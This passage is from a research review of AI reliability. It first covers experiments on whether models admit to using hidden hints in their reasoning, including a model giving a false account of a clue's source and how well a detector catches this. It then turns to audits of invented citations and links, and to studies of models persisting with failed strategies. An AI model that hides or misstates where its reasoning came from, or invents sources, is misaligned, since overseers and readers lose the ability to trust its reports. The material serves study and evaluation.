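METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model may have neither shown how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it. When Dhoot and colleagues replaced their simple hints with ones that required calculation, the rate at which models followed the hints without saying so also fell, to near the no-hint level for most models. They could not tell whether the models had failed to work out those hints or had chosen not to use them.

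The ease of using a hint can't fully explain why models don't mention it, though. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often explained how they had followed a hint even when they could have worked it out without writing anything.

METR's result also depends on what counts as faithful. If a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, a model meets METR's relaxed standard even if it writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 because a dream told it to, and then added 7. That is enough for monitoring, because the calculation from the clue is visible. An automatic detector given the reasoning but not the clue correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those where it had not.

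However, the dream is a false account of the source. Under METR's strict standard, a model must acknowledge using the clue, and the models did not do so reliably even when the clues were complex. A model that needs to reason about a clue has to show its working, but it can still leave out or misstate where the information came from.

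## Citations in published papers and deployed systems

Most people see a model's citations in finished text, such as a research paper or an answer from a search assistant. Readers can check whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. An invented reference is the clearest failure of a source report, because the claim can't have come from a work that doesn't exist.

### How one audit counted invented references

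Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Some of the papers were preprints, which researchers post before peer review. These came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). The rest were journal articles from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

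The researchers searched two large databases for each reference's title, allowing for small differences in spelling, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to sources such as news articles and corrected titles that software had garbled, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched Google Scholar for these and accepted a reference if the work appeared there or if at least three records mentioned its title.

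Even after all this, an unmatched reference may be real. It might name an obscure work or contain a typing error, and papers had such references long before language models. The researchers therefore estimated how far the unmatched rate had risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In simplified form:

invented references in a month = all references that month × (unmatched rate that month − unmatched rate in November 2022)

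Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 3 in 1,000 references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 7 in 1,000 are unmatched now. The excess is 4 in 1,000, so about 57% of the references now unmatched are probably invented. The full calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences people cite. The method can't identify which references are invented, and the correction for chance switches in the hint experiments has the same limitation.

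*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a manual check in which students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each of four collections. In all four, the estimated share of invented references was within the margin of error of the students' findings.

A baseline like this matters because the software can produce false signs of fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier estimate that 17% of references were "phantom" after finding that its extraction software had dropped spaces from some titles and mistaken table fragments for references. Such errors would cancel out in Zhao and colleagues' comparison if they stayed constant over the years, but not if they grew after 2022.

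Their estimates for August 2025, the last month of data, were as follows.

| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025 is partly a forecast, because the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly numbers and used it to fill in the rest of the year. They also checked only a tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers. At a rate of 0.27%, that sample is far too small to contain 8,140 invented references in August, so they must have scaled the number up. Those 8,140 references make up almost two thirds of the August total.

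The forecast could be too high or too low, although Zhao and colleagues have some grounds for calling the estimate conservative. Their matching was lenient, and they left out the 18.2% of references that had no title.

### Where the invented references were

Social science and computer science had the highest rates of invented references. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). Papers by single authors and small teams had more than those by large teams. Last authors on affected papers, who are often the senior ones, had published 27% to 73% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers, depending on the collection.

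The invented references were spread across many papers, with only a few in most of them. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Many authors had apparently accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all. Reviewers rarely caught the invented references either, and an estimated 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints were still there when a journal published the paper.

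A second audit found the same trend but far fewer cases. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found fabricated references in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from early 2026. Retraction Watch gives the total as 4,406 references, while *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives 4,046, so one figure probably has two digits swapped. Either total is fewer than 5 per 100,000 references checked, compared with 270 per 100,000 in Zhao and colleagues' August estimate for PubMed Central. The rate is lower partly because the Topaz total includes earlier years, when fabricated references were rarer, and partly because it covers only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which a fabricated reference may lack.

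Checking by hand makes individual cases more certain but covers less material. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, checked every suspicious reference by hand, and found about 300 papers with at least one reference that seemed not to exist.

### Newer models and older papers

The models improved while these numbers rose. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 study in which 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

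For each finding, the researchers fitted a trend across the models' release dates and compared its value in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding expired if at most a fifth of the effect remained. 44% of the findings had expired, including the one about fake references, and another 34% had weakened. The fake-reference finding could expire with a rate as high as 11%, a fifth of the original 55%, so its expiry alone doesn't show that models have stopped inventing references. The case study is better evidence, and Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads its results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented references is at or near zero.

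This is compatible with the audits, mainly because of timing. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit end in August 2025, more than a year before the date Queen and Zou used for their estimates, and authors may have chosen their references months before posting. That audit therefore can't show how the newest models behave, and the 2026 papers in the Topaz audit are also too early to show this.

Many people also use older or free models. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 then did worse, inventing 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more sources per document, which gives a lawyer more to check even if the rate of invented citations stays the same. None of the audits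 recorded which models people used to write the affected papers, so it is unclear how much older models contributed.

The percentages also have different denominators. Queen and Zou measured the share of model-supplied references that were fake, while the audits measured the share of all references in papers that were fake, and people presumably found most of those references themselves. If models supplied one reference in ten and invented 4% of those, the overall rate would be 0.4%, about the same as on arXiv. The overall rate could rise as more people use models, even while each new model invents fewer references.

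Search also changes the task, because a model can copy a title from a page instead of reconstructing it from training. But models that have a search tool do not always use it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models that could search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched on only 50.3% of questions and answered the rest at length without citing anything.

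Queen and Zou's result is good news for anyone checking references, but it is little evidence of whether models can trace their sources. A model can stop inventing references by learning which works exist, looking them up or declining to cite, all without knowing where its answer came from.

### Whether search assistants' citations exist and support the claim

Three audits from 2026 give figures on citations by systems that search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited links work. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences with the pages they cited. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) did both for agents answering unsolved biomedical questions.

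| Audit | Systems | Citations that exist | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, research tasks | Ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | 87% to 97%, depending on the system | Not measured |
| Rao and colleagues, expert questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 | About 92% of links worked | Not measured |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity | Not measured | About 69% |
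| *OpenBioRQ* | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 | Nearly all, except for GLM-5.1 | 37% fully, 47% partly |

For the research tasks, Rao and colleagues counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages, had no copy of it. They describe their rates as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the worst rate, inventing 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5%, which was better than most of the ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents as a group invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search models. That comparison depends on the Gemini agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the group's links.

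About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy, so the agent had probably found real pages through an outdated index. None of the dead links from four ordinary OpenAI models had one, which suggests that these models sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them from search results. However, each of the four had at most a few dozen dead links.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links. In an example of perseveration, a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds.

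A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Seo and colleagues collected models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had GPT-4o-mini compare 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. GPT-4o-mini agreed closely with human annotators on a sample. It classified 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting their source, ranging from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. In most of these cases, the claim was missing from the page altogether rather than slightly distorted. However, a sound citation could look like a fabrication if the crawler missed part of the page.

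The models that represented their sources accurately often chose unsuitable ones. Claude Haiku drew 30.1% of its citations from types of source that the researchers judged unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. For GPT-5 the figure was only 8.0%, but it misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of cases.

In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of the citations to real papers were to the wrong paper. With a second judge, an Opus model, the figure was 10.6%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that deep research agents mostly linked to working, relevant pages, but their factual accuracy fell as they searched more.

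These rates may not carry over to the apps people use. In *Sources of Truth*, gpt-5.4-mini cited 21 different English-language sites when the researchers called the model directly, while ChatGPT cited 641.

### Why a supporting citation may not be the source

All of these audits measure at most whether a source supports the claim, so they cannot detect post-rationalised citations. Repairing links can produce such citations. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn. If it replaced a dead link and left the claim unchanged, the new page could not have been the claim's source. The citation would still pass a check that the page exists, and perhaps a check that it supports the claim.

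Published papers have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the real references also favoured prominent researchers more than those in comparable papers did. They suspect that models suggested many of these real references too. Looking one up confirms that the paper exists, but doesn't show that the citing authors or the model took anything from it.

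Records of what an assistant retrieved help only a little in tracing where its claims came from. Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that some claims matched search results that the answer didn't cite. The model may have used those pages without citing them, but the claims may equally have come from training.

Outsiders often can't tell which pages the model saw. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) compared the search results that ChatGPT exposed in July 2026 with the sources it credited. Only 5 of the 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 exposed results, so most of the credited pages must have reached the answer some other way. Perplexity and Gemini credited every page they exposed, so their credits don't show which pages mattered.

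Outsiders can rarely run the document-editing experiments on a deployed assistant, because they usually don't control the pages it cites or the search results it receives.

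## Card-sorting tests and tools that silently stop working

Besides tracing where a belief came from, an agent has to respond when a belief or tool that used to work stops working. Psychologists call this set-shifting, or switching from one rule or routine to another when feedback changes. They measure it with a card-sorting game from the 1940s, which several research groups have adapted for language models. A newer test replaces the cards with software tools that fail silently.

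### How the card game works

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, four key cards stay in view, for example one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. The solver has to match another card, say four green crosses, to one of them by colour, shape or number. Nobody tells the solver which rule is right, only whether each match is "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning.

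Suppose the rule is colour, so a card with four green crosses goes with the green triangles, and then the rule changes to shape. The next card shows two blue stars. A solver still matching by colour puts it with the blue crosses and is told "incorrect". This is a perseverative error, because the answer follows the old rule. If the solver matches the next card by colour again, it makes a second perseverative error. If it tries number instead, it is still wrong, but the error is not perseverative.

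Even a perfect solver makes one perseverative error after each rule change, because it can only discover the change by getting an answer wrong. It then guesses between the other two attributes and is wrong half the time, so it makes about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors.

This helps interpret a result from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared five models with 120 people. Four of the models sorted more cards correctly than the people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well. Yet most of the four better models' errors were perseverative, while most of the people's were not. A near-perfect solver would show the same pattern, although Li and colleagues present it as a difference between human and machine learning.

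A low count of perseverative errors can also be misleading. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet under several conditions. The model averaged 6.3 of these errors in its best condition and only 3.1 in its worst, where it hardly ever learned a rule and so seldom had one to persist with.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, use a measure that avoids the first problem:

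perseverative response rate = turns using a rule already ruled out / turns with at least one rule ruled out

Only feedback since the latest change can eliminate a rule. The first error after a change therefore doesn't count, and a perfect solver scores zero.

Any such measure requires knowing which rule the solver used. If a card shows two red circles and is placed with the single red circle, the solver may have matched it by colour or by shape. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using cards that share at most one property with any key card.

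### Why the results conflict

Early results were poor. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kennedy and Nowak in which ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo got only 25.1% of cards right after the rule switched. In April 2025, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, by de Langis, Park and colleagues, reported that six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters got 27% to 44% of cards right, compared with about 77% for people in earlier research. The models did no better after more turns with the same rule, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

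A month later, Hao and colleagues reported human-level flexibility in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best results came from written descriptions of the cards, although the paper's title refers to visual models. The rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The table shows the average number of rules each model completed within 64 cards. The 30 people they tested averaged 4.73 rules.

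| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, immediate answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Text, immediate answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Images, reasoning first | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Text, reasoning first | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The two studies' results agree better than their conclusions suggest. De Langis and colleagues told their models to reply with only the number of the chosen card. Hao and colleagues also tested their models on text questions that they had to answer immediately. The error counts imply that these models got about 37% to 39% of cards right, within the range for the six open models. With reasoning, the same models got about 84% to 87% right. Reasoning can therefore explain most of the conflict, and the difference in model size explains little.

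De Langis and colleagues left out reasoning on purpose. They argue that the human version measures automatic responses because it demands fast answers, so comparing people with a model that deliberates would be unfair. This is reasonable for studying automatic behaviour, but the results apply less to agents that reason before they act.

Two details of their test may also have lowered the scores. The original prompt, as printed in the paper, includes a worked example of the number rule that matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles. That match follows the shape rule, and the correct one was the card with two blue crosses. The rule also changed every 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had learned it. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters followed the current rule on 27% of cards, the previous rule on 36% and neither on 36%. Picking an attribute at random would give similar figures,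 so the 36% for the previous rule is weak evidence of perseveration.

Hao and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, included the hint that the rule would never combine attributes. Without this hint, Gemini completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, and GPT-4o completed 3.5 instead of 4.6, while Claude barely changed. The models did about as well when the researchers replaced the cards with alien planetary systems described by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. This makes it unlikely that the models were repeating memorised answers, though a model could still recognise the structure of the game.

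### Harder cards and newer models

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, all with reasoning. The easy version had the usual three attributes, and the hard version added the card's background colour. Each rule lasted until the solver gave five correct answers in a row. A completed rule scores five divided by the number of cards it took, and an unfinished rule scores zero. A solver that makes exactly one mistake per rule therefore scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The table gives average scores for 11 people and five of the models.

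| Solver | Text, easy | Text, hard | Images, easy | Images, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Seven of the ten models did about as well as people with text, even on the hard version, but only GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models did with images. Models like Grok 4.1 Fast followed the changing rule in text, so their failure with images must have something to do with reading or keeping track of the cards. Scores on the hard image version tended to rise when the researchers added notes listing which attributes the model's recent answers had matched, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

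Some models still fail with both reasoning and text. Qwen3-VL-235B failed even the easy version. Once feedback had ruled out at least one rule, it chose a ruled-out rule on 73% of turns. GLM-4.5V succeeded with three attributes but failed with four.

The hard version also had three levels of ambiguity: no card matched on several attributes, only the first card after a change did, or all the later ones did. An ambiguous card makes "correct" less informative, because the solver can't tell which attribute made the match correct. The results tables combine these levels, so they don't show how much ambiguity mattered.

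### A session in which the tools change

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes a similar test that replaces the cards with software tools, which are closer to an agent's work. The test runs in a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and records the session. On each turn, a user asks the agent to find a meeting time and draft an email proposing it. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a time. All fifteen do the same job, but just one group works at any moment, and the others return only a failure message. Other tools, for checking time zones, rooms and people's preferences, keep working throughout.

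Of the three groups, group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The software then saves the session and continues it as three copies. A works again in one, C works for the first time in another, and B keeps working in the third. After turn 65, the copies that switched to A and C each split into three again, and these run to turn 90. The full tree has nine endpoints, and Ye ran it 16 times for each of four models.

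The copy in which B continues is the no-shift control. It has the same history as the other two copies, so it shows how the agent would have behaved if nothing had changed. Without this control, an agent that always spreads its calls across several groups would seem confused by the change.

### Scoring well and finishing the task

Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, starts from the share of tool calls that go to the working group in each period after a change. It counts only calls to the three interchangeable groups and multiplies the shares together:

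set-shifting accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Here s₁ is the share after the first change, s₂ the share after the second, and K the number of periods counted.

An agent that always calls the working group once and one other group once has a share of 0.5 in every period, so after three changes it scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It can still complete every task, because a turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the required supporting tools and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the email without permission.

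Another agent might follow every change perfectly in half its sessions but miss one change completely in the other half. It would score 1 in the perfect sessions and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.5. That is four times the first agent's score, even though this agent leaves some tasks unfinished.

GPT-5.5 resembles the first agent. After the change from B to C at turn 41, only 25% of its calls went to C, and its set-shifting accuracy over the first two changes was 0.14. But it called all three groups on 51% of turns and included C on 87%, which was enough to complete those turns. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved much the same way. It sent 34% of its calls to C and completed 99% of turns.

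The control makes GPT-5.5's low score look less like a failure to adapt. When B kept working, the model still sent only 52% of its calls there, so it spread its calls even when nothing had changed. However, the switch to C did cut its share by half.

### Returning to an old group or finding a new one

The next table covers turns 41 to 65. Each cell shows the share of calls that went to the working group, then the share of turns completed.

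| Model | Back to A | B carries on (control) | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% / 100% | 52% / 98% | 25% / 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% / 75% | 86% / 94% | 40% / 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 82% / 99% | 40% / 100% | 17% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% / 74% | 70% / 80% | 23% / 39% |

All four models did worst with the new group, C. The agent could see C's tools from the first turn, so "new" means only that they had never worked before. Ye repeated part of the test with GPT-5.5 after swapping the tools' roles, and the group that had never worked still got the smallest share.

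Success after a return to A is harder to interpret, because an agent that kept favoring A throughout would also succeed. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 sent 82% of its calls to A when A worked again, but only 40% to B when B had never stopped working, so it had probably never given up A. In a smaller repeat of the test with a different harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro sent 81% of its calls to A at the start, 20% to B and then 20% to C when those worked, and 89% to A when A worked again.

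An agent can persist with B only if it had settled on B, so failure with C is not always perseveration either. Ye therefore looked for runs in which at least 80% of calls went to B just before the change. DeepSeek met that standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these models left out C in those runs, they nearly always went back to B, the classic perseverative error. MiMo met the standard in only 2 runs, so it mostly failed to form the habit in the first place.

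Transcripts show two ways the models got stuck. In one run, DeepSeek had chosen A at the start and ignored both changes. On turn 41 it tried two of A's tools, wrote that all had failed, took a time from the time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It kept using the same group for the rest of that period. In another run, MiMo responded to the failure by raising its calls from three to eight, all to groups A and B. This is a variation in the sense of Luchins's water jars, since MiMo made more calls but kept the assumption that one of its usual groups would work.

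### Telling the model to switch

Ye tried a plainer error message, telling GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek that a failed tool was temporarily unavailable. Their scores barely changed, though this check used only a handful of runs. The models' main problem was therefore probably not failing to notice that the tool had failed.

Telling the agent what to do next had a much larger effect. Ye added a prompt telling it to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, to "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails", and to avoid mixing groups. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's average set-shifting accuracy over the nine endpoints rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but accuracy barely changed for MiMo (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini (0.25 to 0.32). In one DeepSeek run with the prompt, the agent tried B, then A, then C within turn 41, and used only C for at least the next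 nine turns.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore switch quickly but didn't do so by default. A low score without the prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. It is better evidence of how the model will behave when nobody has given it this instruction, as is often the case when a tool breaks without warning.

However, much of GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 probably reflects fewer redundant calls, since it already completed most of its tasks. Mixing groups was what had lowered its score, and the prompt tells the agent not to mix them. The prompt also stopped GPT-5.5 from leaving out the working group after a change to C, which it had done on 18% of turns. DeepSeek's rate fell from 36% to zero, a more useful improvement because DeepSeek had been failing many more tasks.

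The prompt also includes the strategy: the tools come in groups, and the latest result is the best guide. A high score therefore shows that the model can carry out a good plan, but not that it would have thought of one. MiMo and Gemini may be unable to switch, or they may be worse at following such an instruction over a long session. They were the two weakest models on a general capability index, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

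Card-sorting prompts already include similar advice. Haznitrama and colleagues told their models to keep sorting by an attribute while it worked, and to look for another rule if they thought the rule had changed. The models' human-level scores are therefore more comparable to GPT-5.5's 0.86 than to its 0.14. De Langis and colleagues also told their models to try a different rule after an error, but the advice was not enough when the models ran without reasoning.

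Tool descriptions can change the default too. In another test, Ye gave models five groups of tools for cloud storage. GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when the descriptions presented the groups as parts of one service, but only 1.15 on average when they presented the same groups as rival providers. Its set-shifting accuracy rose from zero to 0.28 with that change. In the scheduling test, the descriptions were neutral and nobody told the agent that the groups were interchangeable, so calling several may have been a sensible precaution.

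Whether the default needs fixing depends on the job. Calling several tools takes more time and money, but it protects against a failure in any one of them. Switching at the first error could also be a bad policy where tools fail briefly and recover. Ye's tools never fail this way, and the paper leaves unpredictable failures to future work.

### Choosing from a list

In all these tests, the right answer is one of a few options the solver already has. The card game has three or four attributes, which the instructions usually name, and Ye's scheduling agent has three groups of tools in its list. A solver that tries each option in turn will soon find the one that works. The tests therefore measure whether a model drops a failed option for another it already has, whereas a trap requires it to come up with an unlisted approach.

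In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that has to work out which objects set off a machine. The instructions describe two kinds of rule but don't mention that the rule might change partway through, as it does in one condition. The researchers added monitors that check for signs that the agent's current ideas can't explain the results. When a rule that used to work stops working, one monitor alerts the agent that the rule seems to have changed and gives it a new step for investigating. This helped the agent drop its outdated rule. But the researchers had written all four monitors in advance, including the one for a changed rule, so the idea that the rule might have changed still came from them.

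## Tasks that cannot be solved by repeating the first approach

A robot arm has to unlock a box by turning a key. Most agents turn the key clockwise until a block stops it. Turning it clockwise again, harder or more slowly, will never open the lock, because this key turns only counterclockwise.

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trap as a task with a hidden cause of failure that repeating the usual approach cannot overcome. The plan itself is wrong, and the agent has to drop the assumption behind it. A slip, by contrast, is a small error in carrying out a sound plan, such as a missed grasp, and the same action may well work the next time.

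### Forty robot tasks and three attempts

LEAF consists of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. A language model controls the arm directly. The model looks at images from two cameras, sends the gripper to a position and sees where the gripper ended up. In 34 of the tasks, one hidden cause makes the usual approach fail. For example, the arm may always stop a fixed distance from where the model sends it, a card may be too thin to pick up from a flat surface, or a box may have a lid that is almost invisible. Each of the other six tasks is longer and has three such causes in sequence.

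The researchers checked every version of every task with two scripted programs. One knew the hidden cause and completed the task, which shows that a solution exists. The other followed the usual approach and failed, as intended.

An attempt lasts until the agent declares it finished or uses up its budget. The agent learns only then whether it succeeded, but not why. In most tasks, the scene then resets to the same layout with the same hidden cause, and the agent tries again, up to three attempts in all. In six tasks, the scene stays as the agent left it because the agent has to fix what it disturbed. The agent keeps its full record of earlier attempts, including its own reasoning.

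Extra attempts raise the success rate even for an agent that learns nothing, because it may not repeat a chance mistake. Xie and colleagues therefore added a memory-free retry, in which the scene is reset and a new copy of the agent starts with no record of the failure. They attribute to experience only the success beyond what these retries achieve.

Six models each tried three versions of every task, 120 in total.

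| Model | Succeeded on first attempt | First attempt without any error | Succeeded within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 6.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 15.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.5% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 3.3% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% |

The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus is too small to be meaningful. Both models made an error and fixed it during most of their successful first attempts, so they often correct themselves before anyone tells them they have failed.

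On the tasks that reset, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts. Its success rate rose to 62% with retries but no record of earlier attempts, and to 86% with retries and that record. Repetition alone therefore accounts for about 17 points of the rise, and the record for about 24. Opus's rates under the same three conditions were 44%, 58% and 79%. The record helped the weaker models less, adding 12.7 points for Sonnet and 10.8 for DeepSeek.

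### Repeating the choice that failed

These recovery rates seem inconsistent with the same agents' behavior on four tasks that Xie and colleagues examined closely. In one, the agent has to take a thin card off a shelf, which it can do by sliding one end over the edge and gripping it there. One end of the card is weighted, and if that end comes out first, the card tips off the shelf. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Opus slid out the weighted end again in 10 of 11 retries.

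Another task is to stack four boxes and put a cup on top. The boxes look identical, but one is an empty carton that collapses under load. In 15 of 17 cases, the attempt after a collapse also ended in a collapse. Between attempts, agents typically adjusted their speed or shifted positions slightly. In terms of Luchins's water jars, these changes are variations on the same approach.

The card result is stronger because choosing an end at random would repeat the mistake only half the time. In the stacking task, a random order would put another box on top of the carton three times in four, so 15 of 17 is not far above chance. Still, the carton visibly buckles, and an agent that noticed which box gave way should have avoided the mistake much more often than chance.

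The agents could make the required movements. When the researchers told new agents the hidden cause, GPT-6 Astra and Opus succeeded in all nine runs of the card task. Opus also succeeded in all four runs of the stacking task and in 75% to 100% of runs on the other two tasks.

The high recovery rate and the persistence are compatible because they describe different sets of failures. Opus failed its first attempt on 63 of the 120 versions and later solved 42 of those 63. The failures included slips, which a retry can fix, and traps that became obvious once the agent had run into them. The four tasks account for only 12 of the 120 versions, all with deceptive shapes or hidden physical properties. Counting retries also gives more weight to versions that take more attempts, since a version the agent solves on its second attempt contributes one retry and a version it never solves contributes two.

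The most extreme of the four tasks involves a box with a clear lid. Four models made 36 attempts at it, the maximum possible, and none removed the lid. This task accounts for three of the 21 versions that Opus never solved.

The agents' repeated choices more likely came from what the models learned in training than from memory of the failure. Agents with no history had made the same choices on their first attempts, so starting afresh would often have led to the same mistake. Cards in the training data rarely have a weight hidden in one end.

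### Whether the difficulty lies in diagnosis

Xie and colleagues argue that the strongest models fail mainly because they do not work out why the first attempt failed. To test this, they took failed first attempts from eight tasks with deceptive shapes or hidden physics. They gave a fresh agent the record of the failure, added information step by step, and allowed one retry. The table combines two rounds of the experiment, and each row adds to the information in the row above.

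| What the agent knew | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt had failed | 13 of 30 (43%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| How far the result was from the goal | 16 of 30 (53%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| The hidden cause | 28 of 30 (93%) | 20 of 28 (71%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| A repair that works | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 28 (86%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

This is good evidence in Opus's case. Knowing the cause raised its success rate by 40 points, and it needed no further help with the repair. GPT-6 Astra succeeded six more times after learning how far it had missed the goal, and another six after then learning the cause. Sonnet still failed in 39% of runs when it knew the cause, largely because it handles objects poorly. It kept hold of the object on 30% of its first grasps, compared with 68% for Opus.

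Naming the cause can also reveal much of the solution. An agent that knows there is a lid on the box hardly needs to invent a new approach. The experiment shows that Opus can find a repair once it knows the cause, but it doesn't show how well Opus would do if it only suspected that one of its assumptions was wrong.

Three runs on the clear-lid task illustrate a missed diagnosis. The agent has to put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue one. On its first attempt, Opus released both blue cubes onto the lid and declared the task complete. A fresh agent, which knew only that this attempt had failed, tried to lower a blue cube to a height of 4.5 centimetres, but the arm stopped at 6.1. The agent decided that it had grazed the front wall, so it moved the cube inwards and tried again. When the arm stopped at the same height, the agent concluded that the cube was resting on the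 floor of the box and used the rest of its budget on small sideways corrections.

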